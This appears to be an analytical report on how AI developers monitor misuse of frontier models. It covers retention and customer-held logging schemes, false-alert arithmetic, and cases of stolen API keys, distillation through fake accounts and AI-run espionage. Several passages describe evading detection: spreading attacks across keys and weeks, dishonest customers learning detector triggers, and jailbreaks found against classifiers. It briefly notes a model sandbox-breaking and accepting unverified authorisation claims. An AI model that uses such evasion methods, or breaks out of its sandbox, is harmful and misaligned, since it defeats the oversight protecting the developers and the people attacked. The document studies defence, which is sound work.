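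When a thief uses a customer's login, the best clue is often a change in how the account is used. For example, an insurer's account that has summarised claims during office hours for a year might start reviewing network software at three in the morning, from another country and at ten times the usual volume. Each request might look ordinary, and software can detect the change only if it has a record of the account's normal use. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that some of the misuse the company has seen involved credentials stolen from business customers, and that such thefts are difficult to detect without monitoring traffic.

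### The 30-day rule

When Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, it used these arguments to justify a new rule. The company would keep customers' requests and the models' answers for 30 days so that its software could compare them across sessions and accounts. It promised not to train models on this data.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that Anthropic argued for keeping data "for a meaningful period of time" but not for 30 days in particular. The length matters because an attacker can spread a project over several weeks. If the project has six steps and the attacker takes one a week, a 30-day record can contain five of them, while a record of less than a week never contains more than one. An attacker who knows the limit can work more slowly, but that gives defenders more time to patch their systems.

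In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic said its data retention rule posed "real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow, but was essential for detecting sophisticated attacks. Anthropic did not apply a similar rule to its latest Opus model, according to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*.

### What regulated customers objected to

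The customers Anthropic consulted mostly agreed that monitoring was justified. Large companies already watch for dishonest employees, and many wanted help doing the same for AI agents. The customers were more concerned about where the data would be stored and who would read it.

A bank that gives sensitive data to another company may have to notify all its customers, change its contracts and meet internal rules on storage and auditing. Some documents are also closed to outsiders, such as privileged legal advice, financial information that is not yet public, and drug safety reports. The bank or drug company has staff with permission to read them, but Anthropic's reviewers do not have that permission. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* adds that the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and the rules for health and financial records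 make it awkward for companies to approve retention by a provider.

Keeping customers' data also raises a security objection, which is strongest for restricted models. A defender's conversations with Mythos may describe unpatched flaws. If Anthropic stores a month of these conversations for all its customers, someone who stole them could learn how to attack many of those customers. Leaving the records with each customer limits how much one theft can expose.

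On 1 September Anthropic announced that it would replace its own storage with an arrangement called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Until this was ready, for up to 12 weeks, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero data retention, and so without the records that Anthropic had called essential. Fable's public safeguards reduced the danger, but competition probably influenced the decision too. OpenAI had announced its own answer two weeks earlier, and the Wall Street Journal, as cited by The Next Web, saw this as an attempt to win over unhappy Anthropic customers.

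### How the two systems work

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards stores a bank's requests and the model's answers in the bank's own cloud storage. The bank encrypts them with its own keys, decides who may open them and logs each access. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that customers must still keep the records for 30 days. Jon Turow, Anthropic's head of safeguards for its most advanced models, told her that Anthropic software, run by the cloud service, would occasionally scan the records for 15 minutes at a time.

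If the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a "Safety Case". Help Net Security reports that the case contains no requests or answers, and that the bank's security team can load it into its existing alert software. The team then looks up the conversations in the bank's own storage and decides what to do.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a similar system, called Private Safety Processing, in which software searches related requests for patterns while the text stays on infrastructure that the customer controls. The customer gets the full alert, and OpenAI sees only its category and severity. OpenAI can enforce its rules on that basis, and a customer that disagrees can appeal and choose to share the text. The one exception is that OpenAI keeps images its software flags as apparent child sexual abuse material, and its staff review them, because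 the law requires OpenAI to report such material.

OpenAI also offers a version in which it stores the records itself, called Private Retention.

| | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Zero data retention with Private Safety Processing | Private Retention with Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the records are | The customer's cloud storage | Storage the customer controls | OpenAI's servers |
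| Who holds the keys | The customer | The customer controls the encrypted storage | The customer, according to OpenAI's August announcement |
| What reads the records | Anthropic's software; on Amazon Bedrock and Google's platform, the cloud provider runs it | OpenAI's automated review | OpenAI's automated review |
| Who receives an alert | The customer, with details; Anthropic, without access to the related data | The customer, in full; OpenAI, as a category and severity | The customer, in full; OpenAI, as a category and severity |
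| Who can act | The customer decides how to respond; Anthropic's role is unclear | OpenAI can enforce its rules; the customer can investigate and appeal | OpenAI can enforce its rules; the customer can investigate and appeal |

By late November neither system was open to everyone. Anthropic had released Enterprise Frontier Safeguards as a public beta for eligible organisations. It worked on Bedrock, Google Cloud and Anthropic's own platform, with Microsoft Foundry to follow. It is unclear whether the beta will end the restrictions on Anthropic's verification programme on Bedrock.

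OpenAI's developer documentation described Private Safety Processing as an option for customers that get prior approval, set up their own storage and meet further technical requirements. OpenAI had promised a technical white paper in September. The documentation now refers customers to an appendix of that paper, so OpenAI has evidently released the paper, at least to customers.

Both systems are for businesses. Mint's *Anthropic data retention policy changed* reports that Anthropic's June rule still applied to non-enterprise users of its Mythos-class models, and OpenAI's system does not cover consumer ChatGPT plans. Limiting the systems to businesses is reasonable because developers usually know less about other users than about a bank, but it gives an honest independent researcher less privacy.

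### What the customer has to trust

Both developers promise that their staff can't read the text, but their software has to read it to detect misuse. Encrypting the records with a customer's key keeps employees from reading them, but the scanner can't check them unless the customer lets it decrypt them. The customer therefore has to trust that the scanner sends out only a short alert. Gogia thinks such a system is entirely feasible, and that the difficulty is verifying what it does.

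In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Sai Deep Tetali proposes combining encryption with confidential computing and remote attestation. Confidential computing uses special hardware to protect data while a program is working on it, even from the company that runs the server. Remote attestation gives the customer cryptographic proof of which program the server is running. The customer could then release the key to its encrypted data only to a program that the customer, or an auditor it trusts, has examined.

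Tetali lists software updates among the unsolved problems. When attackers invent a new method, the developer wants to change its detector quickly, but the customer has examined only the old version. Examining each update gives attackers more time, while letting the developer update the detector freely means the original examination gives the customer much less assurance.

The details of Private Retention are also unclear. In August OpenAI said that customers would control the keys to records on its servers and that its staff would have no copies. The documentation says only that the records are encrypted, and allows human review if the law requires it. Such review implies that the records can be decrypted, perhaps with the customer's help. According to Metz, OpenAI is also testing private inference, which would hide requests and answers from the company even while the model processes them.

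### When the customer investigates itself

Leaving the investigation to the customer works well if the customer is honest and a thief has stolen only an API key. The thief can't open the bank's storage, and the bank's security team can cancel the key when it gets the alert. The team may also resolve a false alarm faster than Anthropic could, by asking a colleague whether he was testing a server at 3 a.m.

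A dishonest customer is much harder to deal with. A front company that had passed vetting would receive the alerts about its own attack and could dismiss them all. It would also learn which requests trigger the detector and could adjust its requests to avoid it. An intruder who had taken over a company's cloud account would have the same advantages, and might delete the records or stop the scanner from reading them.

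When Anthropic announced its system in September, it said alerts would go directly to customers and did not mention receiving them itself. In November, Turow told Metz that Anthropic would also get an alert, but without access to the related data. This is an important improvement because, if one company kept setting off alerts for exploit development, Anthropic would have a reason to ask questions even if the company insisted nothing was wrong.

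It is less clear what Anthropic would do if the answers were unconvincing. The company can withdraw access from members of its verification programme at its discretion, but it apparently hasn't said whether it would suspend an ordinary Fable customer that ignored alerts. It is also uncertain how much Anthropic learns when a cloud provider runs the safeguards, because Help Net Security reports that the entire data flow then stays in the provider's environment.

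OpenAI has a clearer way to take over an investigation. It can withdraw zero data retention from a particular customer for particular models if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. Under this arrangement, called Safety Retention, OpenAI may keep the content that its classifiers flag and have people read it, but it must first notify the customer in writing. The warning would help an honest company with an intruder. A dishonest company would probably stop before OpenAI collected any evidence, although the notice might still end the misuse, at least on OpenAI's models.

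A developer still knows quite a lot about how customers use its model without keeping the text of their requests. OpenAI says it collects account details, usage statistics and billing information, and its limits on where it stores customers' content don't cover these. A sudden jump in volume could therefore reveal a stolen key without anyone reading a request. Automated checks still examine each request as it arrives, and the developer or its cloud partner can still close an account. But the developer can't confirm what a user was trying to do if it has only the category and severity level of a flagged request.

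Separate storage may also make it harder to detect an attack spread over several companies. A thief with keys from five firms could do a fifth of the work through each. If Anthropic held all the records, it could look for similarities between the accounts. A scanner that reads each firm's storage separately might find only five fragments that each look harmless. Anthropic could compare alerts from different firms, but only if each fragment was suspicious enough to trigger one. OpenAI lists coordination across accounts among the problems it wants to solve, but neither company has made clear whether its system can connect different customers' accounts.

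Two rules would make self-review safer. The developer could pause a customer's access to the restricted model while the scanner can't read that customer's records. It could also require a customer that dismissed several severe alerts to share the relevant text or lose access. The text could go to an independent reviewer with permission to read regulated data, rather than to the developer. Either company may already have rules like these in its contracts.

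### Why most alerts are false

When misuse is rare, even a good detector produces mostly false alerts. Suppose a developer monitors 100,000 accounts for a month and 20 of them are misused. A detector that catches 90% of the misused accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would produce 18 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so less than 2% of its alerts would be true.

If the developer monitors only 2,000 vetted accounts and 2 of them are misused, the same detector produces about 22 alerts, of which about 8% are true. The table compares this with a case where misuse is rarer among vetted accounts. The fractions are averages over many months.

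| Accounts monitored | Misused accounts | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 of all kinds | 20 (1 in 5,000) | 18 | 1,000 | 1.8% |
| 2,000 vetted, misuse more common | 2 (1 in 1,000) | 1.8 | 20 | 8.3% |
| 2,000 vetted, misuse equally common | 0.4 (1 in 5,000) | 0.36 | 20 | 1.8% |
| 2,000 vetted, misuse much rarer | 0.04 (1 in 50,000) | 0.04 | 20 | 0.2% |

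If each alert takes half an hour to review, alerts from the 100,000 accounts take about 509 hours a month, enough work for three full-time reviewers. Alerts from the 2,000 vetted accounts take 11 hours at most. Restricting access to a small group makes careful human review practical, however common misuse is.

Human review is valuable because suspending every flagged account in the larger group would cut off more than 50 honest users for each misuser. Reviewers who confirmed 90% of the true alerts and dismissed 95% of the false ones would leave about 16 true alerts and 50 false ones, so roughly a quarter of the remaining alerts would be correct. Anthropic accepts that human reviewers still help by confirming misuse and clearing false alarms. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted in August that OpenAI had given few details of how it would handle false alarms,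 beyond letting customers investigate and appeal.

Another difficulty is that customers who review their own alerts would rarely see a true one. If the 100,000 accounts belonged to 1,000 companies of equal size, each company would get about one alert a month and a true one about every four and a half years. Staff who have dismissed 50 false alerts may not look closely at the next. Gogia describes zero data retention as moving the burden of investigation to the customer, and a large bank can handle that more easily than a small hospital. Customers could tell the developer which alerts were false, so that it could improve the detector without seeing any text.

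The rise from under 2% to about 8% depends on misuse being five times as common among vetted accounts as among all accounts. This could happen, because a less restricted model attracts people who want to attack something, and thieves have more reason to steal its accounts. But vetting is supposed to make misuse rarer. If misuse were as common among vetted accounts as among all accounts, the share of alerts that are correct would be 1.8%, and if vetting made misuse much rarer, the share would fall to 0.2%. A long run of false alerts could therefore mean that the vetting is good, or that the detector misses the real attackers.

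Vetted security workers are also likely to trigger more false alerts than other users. If the detector wrongly flagged 5% of them instead of 1%, under 2% of alerts would point to real misuse, even if 2 of the 2,000 accounts were being misused.

Vetting can help detection more reliably by giving the detector better information. A penetration tester could tell the developer which systems a client had authorised them to test, and when. The detector could then ignore expected attacks on those systems and flag attacks on others. If this cut the share of honest accounts falsely flagged from 1% to 0.1% without missing more misuse, about 15% of alerts would identify real misuse, even if misuse were no more common among vetted accounts than among others.

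## Stolen keys, false accounts and resold access

Three well-documented cases show the main ways people gain access to AI models without permission. Microsoft sued a group it calls Storm-2139 for stealing customers' keys and using them to sell access. Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of copying Claude through thousands of false accounts. It also reported a spying campaign, GTG-1002, whose operators used ordinary accounts under false pretences. None of these cases involved a model as capable as Mythos, but the same methods could work against one.

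| | Storm-2139 | Copying of Claude | GTG-1002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where and when published | US court papers, December 2024 and February 2025; Microsoft's blog, February 2025 | Anthropic's website, 23 February 2026 | Anthropic's website, November 2025 |
| How they got access | Keys stolen from Microsoft's customers; **partly unknown** how | About 24,000 false accounts and services that resell access | Ordinary accounts under false pretences |
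| What exposed them | Forbidden images made with customers' keys | Repetitive requests, and links between accounts | **Unclear** |
| How long it lasted | At least 26 July to 17 September 2024 | **Unclear** | **Start unclear**; Anthropic investigated for ten days after detecting it |
| What the company did | Replaced the keys, sued, seized a website, prepared criminal referrals | Built new detectors, tightened some sign-up checks, shared clues with other companies | Banned accounts, warned victims, worked with authorities |
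| Whether they returned | **Unclear**; Microsoft thought it likely if they got new keys | Yes, according to Anthropic | **Unclear** |

Most of the gaps are about how long the misuse lasted and whether the culprits came back, the facts that would best show how well the controls worked.

### Storm-2139 and the customers' keys

In late July 2024 Microsoft noticed that some customers' API keys were being used to produce content its rules forbid. According to Microsoft's proposed *Amended Complaint* (2025), a group had stolen the keys from several companies and used them to make thousands of harmful images with the Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft sells OpenAI's models. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes how some members built the tools, others sold access to them at various prices, and users made the images, many of them sexual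 pictures of celebrities.

Microsoft wrote on its blog that the group had collected exposed keys from public sources. Programmers sometimes leave a key in code they publish, where anyone can copy it. In the complaint, however, Microsoft said it did not know exactly how the group had obtained all the keys.

Microsoft already restricted Azure OpenAI to customers who met its eligibility criteria, and the companies whose keys were stolen had presumably met them. The group never had to apply, because each stolen key gave it the access Microsoft had approved for the key's owner.

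Microsoft lets some Azure customers loosen the content filters or switch off abuse monitoring, and it stores no requests from those who switch monitoring off. Microsoft does not say whether any of the stolen keys belonged to such a customer. A thief with such a customer's key would have faced weaker safeguards and left fewer records.

According to the dates in the complaint, the group kept using stolen keys for about seven weeks after Microsoft discovered the theft, until the company cancelled and replaced them. Microsoft probably spent some of that time working out whose keys had been stolen, since cancelling a key also cuts off its legitimate owner.

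In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a Virginia court, which let it seize a website the group relied on. Two months later Microsoft named four defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Suspected members of the group wrote to Microsoft's lawyers blaming one another, which the company took as a sign that the lawsuit was deterring them. The lawsuit evidently frightened some of them, but that is weak evidence that they stopped. The complaint also contains only Microsoft's allegations.

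### Copying through false accounts

Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, requires many exchanges. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. It says the three companies got round this through resellers, which run large networks of false accounts and sell access to them.

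None of the three had replied publicly or to journalists when TechInformed reported the accusations, but their silence is not an admission. Fortune (2026) asked where theft ends and standard industry practice begins. Anthropic calls distillation a legitimate method that developers routinely use on their own models, but it accuses these companies of using false accounts and breaking its terms and regional restrictions.

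The campaigns averaged about 670 exchanges per account, which is not remarkable for a business customer. Anthropic found them by looking at many accounts together. The accounts it attributes to DeepSeek had identical traffic patterns, coordinated timing and shared payment methods. It linked others to Moonshot because request metadata matched the public profiles of Moonshot's senior staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

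Banning accounts had little lasting effect. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 false accounts at once and replaced any that Anthropic banned. It also mixed the copying with other customers' requests.

Anthropic's threat report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accuses seven Chinese companies, including the same three. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) dates the report to 10 September.

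| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million from May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure |
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million from May to July |
| Zhipu | Not accused | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
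| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
| SenseTime | Not accused | No figure |

The increase looks large from these numbers, but Anthropic also improved its detectors during the year and may have found campaigns it would previously have missed. It has not published the underlying records, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the increase is due to better detection. Other developers report the same problem. OpenAI's *Security* page, for example, lists a 30 September post about disrupting a coordinated distillation campaign.

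Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot secretly passed its customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as coming from Moonshot's model. In one ten-day period it relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 false accounts. That is an average of fewer than six requests per account per day, so a detector that checked each account separately would have had almost no evidence of abuse.

If the accusations are right, copying weakens tiered access by shortening the time before attackers have a comparable model without the safeguards. Anthropic says, without giving figures, that its own research found a copied model can gain dangerous abilities even when the copied exchanges contain little about cybersecurity or biology.

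Some evidence suggests that safeguards made copying harder. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to copy Fable's cyber abilities, gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results, and moved to Opus 4.6 and another American developer's model. Anthropic has seen no attempts to copy Mythos. Vetting may explain this, but the companies may also have found Opus good enough and much easier to access.

### GTG-1002

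In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an operation using Claude Code to attack roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic had high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. Its *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* reports a handful of confirmed break-ins.

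Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it found them. The Hacker News (2025) adds that the company introduced defences to flag similar attacks. Ten days is shorter than Microsoft's seven weeks, but it is counted from when Anthropic noticed the operation, and the group might have been active for days or months by then.

An attack on a company's network involves much the same work as an authorised test of it, so the problem of telling identical requests apart extends to whole operations. In 2025 Anthropic did not yet have its Cyber Verification Program to help distinguish attacks from authorised tests.

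It is not clear whether the same group returned, but its methods spread. A year later, Anthropic reported that every class of attacker it had investigated was now using similar methods.

### Keys stolen from customers in 2026

Anthropic's September report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In several of them, the attackers used other people's keys. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding money not to publish it, took AI keys while inside victims' systems. They used one of these keys for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations.

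A French-speaking activist, whom Anthropic calls GTG-50029, used only stolen keys to run a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks, and got into at least 14 of 42 targets. The activist spread the work across several keys, which mixed it with the owners' normal traffic. A thief who adds a little traffic to each of many busy accounts can avoid the sudden change in habits described in the earlier example of an insurer's account.

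Anthropic points out that a criminal can sell a stolen key, use it for free computing and hide behind its owner's identity. The hidden identity is the biggest problem for tiered access, because when a vetted company's account triggers an alert, the developer sees the name of an organisation it already trusts.

A seven-day limit on keys, like the one in Anthropic's verification programme, could have cut the ShinyHunters affiliates' access from three weeks to at most one, but some thieves use stolen credentials within minutes. Help Net Security's *An average of 8 minutes is all hackers need to log in* (2026) describes 27 confirmed infections with credential-stealing malware, in which attackers logged in an average of eight minutes after infection. The cases come from one security firm, Elastic, and the credentials were not specifically for AI services, so the average is only a rough guide.

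Some of this malware now targets AI accounts. RBC-Ukraine's *Пароль більше не потрібен* reports that the security company SpyCloud has counted more than 130,000 infections with one such program, WardenStealer, since August 2026. The program copies the files that keep a user logged in to tools such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. A thief with a valid copy needs neither the password nor the second login step. Many of the infected computers may have had no AI account worth stealing.

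An intruder may not need to steal the credentials. Help Net Security reports that an attacker connected to someone's Windows computer and gave instructions to the copy of Claude Code already installed there. Elastic's Mike Nichols said that such activity "looks exactly like the employee who installed it". If that employee were a vetted penetration tester, the model's developer would see the tester's account being used on the tester's computer for roughly the expected kind of work.

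### Attempts to reach restricted models

Anthropic says criminal groups now seek access to restricted models through AI vendors, evaluators and trusted access programmes. The best-documented attempt is by GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking group that had previously broken into hotel booking and financial companies. The group tricked an AI vendor's automated testing system into revealing keys to several developers' models, then used them to continue attacking the vendor and others.

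The same group attacked about 30 AI companies in around four days. Its stated goal was to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. Anthropic says the group tried more than a dozen routes and all of them failed, but does not explain why. Anthropic may have kept its unreleased models well separated from ordinary keys, or the group may not have broken into a company that had access. The second explanation would be less reassuring, because the group that used Mythos Preview in April got in through a company that had access.

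Anthropic apparently describes no case in which a vetted security worker misused approved access or a thief used a partner's key to reach Mythos. This is mildly encouraging, but the access programmes were new during most of the period, and a dishonest member would be among the hardest people to catch.

Two other cases should worry anyone who designs a vetting process. A ShinyHunters affiliate claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the affiliate had also broken into and extorted. GTG-50020 ran false websites that passed victims through a genuine identity check and captured the verified session. Anthropic does not report that anyone has used this method against an AI developer. If someone did, the developer would verify the victim's genuine documents but give access to the attacker.

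The September report also describes a case in which intermediaries hid the users. In May 2026 Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application that proposed making a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade immunity. An investigation led to a platform that served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists linked to civilian or military institutions, in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. The platform sent its traffic through the United States and used a service with zero data retention.

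Anthropic banned the accounts it had linked to the platform. The operator returned within days, and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions under new identities. Meanwhile, the scientists continued to reach Claude through companies with zero data retention. Anthropic calls these companies partners, though here they acted as intermediaries. People using Claude through another company's account were much harder for Anthropic to remove than those whose accounts it could see.

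Some developers close the accounts of people who misuse their models and also try to block them from opening new ones. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI did both in August against a scam operation in Poipet, Cambodia. Blocking helps if the developer can recognise the same people when they sign up again, but resellers make that difficult.

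### What threat reports can show

A threat report is good evidence that a method of misuse exists, but poor evidence of how common it is. The GTG-50029 case shows that thieves run long campaigns on stolen AI keys. Anthropic says that its cases are not typical and that it chose the most notable and novel ones.

Readers also cannot tell from the reports what share of misuse a developer catches. If a developer publishes 20 cases, the total could be 25 or 2,000. A longer report the following year could mean more misuse, better detection or a greater willingness to publish.

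The companies are also reporting on their own controls, so they have reasons to leave out embarrassing failures and to publish cases that support their policies. Anthropic used the February report to argue for export controls on advanced chips. In September it concluded from its biology cases that trusted user programmes were the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities, and it was already running such a programme. Both positions may be right, but neither follows from a handful of cases the company selected itself.

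The National (2026) quotes a social media user who complained that Anthropic's claims "cannot be verified". The complaint is partly fair, because Anthropic published internet addresses and domain names that other security teams can compare with their own records, but not the conversations or most of the evidence that links accounts to particular companies.

Anthropic's admissions that a banned operator returned within days and that users continued to get in through its partners are probably true, because a company gains little by making them. Its assurance that it found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos is less reliable, because it depends on how well the company looked. Anthropic's count of misuse cases also omits the April use of Mythos Preview, which fell within the reporting period. Anthropic may not regard the group involved as malicious, but readers could easily mistake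 the report for a complete list.

Outside investigators could help estimate how many operations a developer misses, using much the same method biologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose a developer finds 40 operations in a year, outsiders find 30, and ten are on both lists. The developer has found a third of the outsiders' cases. If it finds the same share of all operations, there were about 120 in total, including 60 that neither group found.

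The estimate would be too low if both sides mostly caught careless offenders, but it would be better than no estimate. Developers already have some of the necessary information. Anthropic, for example, says it first identified a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from an outside research group. It could publish how many of its cases began with a tip and how many of the outsiders' cases it had already found.

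### What vetting would have stopped

Vetting works best against people who open their own accounts. The copying campaigns depended on thousands of accounts, so requiring a photo ID and a live selfie would have made them much more expensive, but would not have ended them. Anthropic reports that SenseTime bought records of other users' conversations with Claude from data vendors, which required no account.

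Weak vetting can also let people gain access under false pretences. Anthropic said in February that false accounts most often came through its arrangements for education, security research and start-ups, and it tightened the checks on all three. People who want many accounts naturally look for a category of user that the developer treats generously.

Anthropic's current checks would probably have blocked the accounts that GTG-1002 used. But a state-sponsored group can also set up a plausible security company or steal a real company's key. Vetting would still have slowed the group down and given investigators more to examine.

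The scientists on the hidden platform are a harder case because many of them seem to have been who they claimed to be. An identity check on the platform's operator would have revealed nothing about them. Anthropic would have had to check each scientist, as it does when outside platforms offer direct access under its cyber programme, and then decide whether to serve that person's institution.

Vetting would not have stopped Storm-2139, the ShinyHunters affiliates or GTG-50029 once they had the keys, because the keys belonged to legitimate customers. Stricter vetting may even make such thefts more common. If criminals can no longer open accounts with the abilities they want, they have more reason to steal access to a vetted company's account. A developer that tightens its vetting therefore needs to tighten account security at the same time. Otherwise, attackers may mostly switch from opening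 their own accounts to breaking into those of vetted customers.

The attacker who claimed to have earned bug bounties might have passed vetting. Rewards from well-known companies look like good evidence of legitimate security work, and these were apparently genuine. The developer could not have learned from an application form that the same person was extorting the companies that paid the bounties. It would have had to detect the extortion later, from what the person asked the model to do.

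## Tests of the safeguards and figures from the programmes

Tiered access works only if the public version of a model withholds the abilities reserved for vetted users. Fable and Mythos are the same model, so only safeguards prevent an ordinary subscriber from using Mythos's abilities. Developers, government institutes and private testers have all tried to bypass safeguards of this kind to see how well they work.

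Most published tests concern the classifiers. These tests can show that a classifier blocks dangerous requests, but not whether vetting keeps dishonest people out of the more permissive tiers. Even if both safeguards worked perfectly, total harm might not fall, because attackers could use something else.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has documented its blocking classifiers in unusual detail. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team started with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what a model may and may not help with. They used a language model to generate examples of permitted and prohibited conversations, then trained classifiers on them. One classifier screened requests, and another checked each answer as the model generated it and could stop it partway through.

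The team invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours attacking it, with a plausible range of about 3,200 to 7,400. They extracted some harmful information, but nobody got all ten answers at even half the detail an unguarded model would give. When the team required roughly the same detail as an unguarded model, no attacker got more than six answers.

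One report looked like a success until the team found a software error that had let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer. The classifier had worked, so testing it alone would have missed the error in the surrounding system.

The prototype refused too many harmless requests for practical use, so Sharma and colleagues trained smaller classifiers with a constitution about chemical weapons. In automated tests, the model with these classifiers refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts kept out of the training data, compared with 14% without them. The classifiers raised the refusal rate for ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing required by 23.7%. The thousands of hours of human attacks were on the much stricter prototype, so these figures describe a different system.

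### The 2026 successor

Further attacks on the older design were more successful. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers found 13 "high-risk" flaws, meaning attacks that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. Four of these worked on all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours to find.

The new design judges an answer together with the question that prompted it. To save money, it also works in two stages. A probe that reads the model's internal activity checks everything at almost no cost, and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier for a second look. Cunningham and colleagues compared four versions:

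| Version | High-risk flaws | Attempts | Flaws per million attempts | Computing cost, older design = 100 | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Question and answer judged together | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 28 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

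The cost saving is very large, and most users would not notice one refusal in 2,000 requests. There is less evidence that the final version is the strongest. If it were no better than the older design, attackers would be expected to find about 3.7 flaws in 198,000 attempts, and they would find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Attackers found eight flaws in nearly a million attempts on the three newer versions combined, which is less than half the older design's rate and better evidence of progress.

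Attackers spent 1,736 hours on the final version without finding a universal jailbreak. Nobody in the bounty programme found one for the previous version either, but experts outside it did, with considerable effort and automated tools. Whether a bounty programme finds a jailbreak therefore depends partly on who takes part.

A successful attack doesn't always give the attacker the model's full capability. When Cunningham and colleagues gave the model a science test using two of the attacks on the older design, its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other. Such a loss matters most to a novice, who can't tell which answers are wrong. But the difference between the two attacks suggests that someone could find one that reduces accuracy less.

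### Fable's safety margin

The line is probably harder to draw in cybersecurity, where defenders and attackers want many of the same things. Anthropic sets Fable's cyber classifiers to block many requests that are likely to be harmless, so that an attacker who gets slightly past them reaches only this "safety margin" and gets nothing very dangerous. Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than for any earlier model.

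The safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions at launch, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. That figure includes correct blocks as well as mistaken ones. The Hacker News (2026) reported that more than 1,000 hours of bug-bounty work on Fable 5 had produced no universal jailbreak.

After the June dispute over the bypass that Amazon's researchers had found, Anthropic trained another classifier, which blocked that technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. The 99% figure covers only that technique and is weak evidence of how well the classifier would block a new one. Anthropic's later tests also supported its claim that the bypass gave users little extra capability, since every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration in Amazon's report.

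Later versions have interrupted users less. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported in August that an update had cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85%. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, including about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. If nearly all the blocks were in those two subjects, cybersecurity made up about three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks.

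Anthropic says Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as before. The number of blocks can't confirm or refute this, because blocks fall both when a classifier makes fewer mistakes and when the developer decides to allow more. The system card for Fable 5.1 reports both fewer mistaken blocks than Fable 5 had at launch and a policy change that lets everyone use the model to find vulnerabilities in source code. The public tier therefore no longer withholds one of the abilities that made Mythos Preview alarming in April. Exploit writing and penetration testing remain restricted.

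### What the system cards measure

Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 says it had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. This is a narrower claim than having found no jailbreak at all. Anthropic is drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, and its proposal scores a jailbreak on four points:

- how far it takes the user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
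- how little skill and effort someone needs to turn it into an attack
- how easily other people could find or obtain it.

Scoring jailbreaks is more useful than counting them, and it would have helped in June, when the government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious one bypass was. The scores still require judgement, and it would be better if someone other than the model's developer assigned them.

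The same card reports some weakening in the model beneath the classifiers. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, and it accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation more readily than Opus 5 did. That may help honest users, such as the students in Campbell and colleagues' study, but it also helps people who lie about being authorised. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi noted further declines on some measures in the next system card. He wasn't worried, because most scores remained very high and he suspected that the grading was often wrong.

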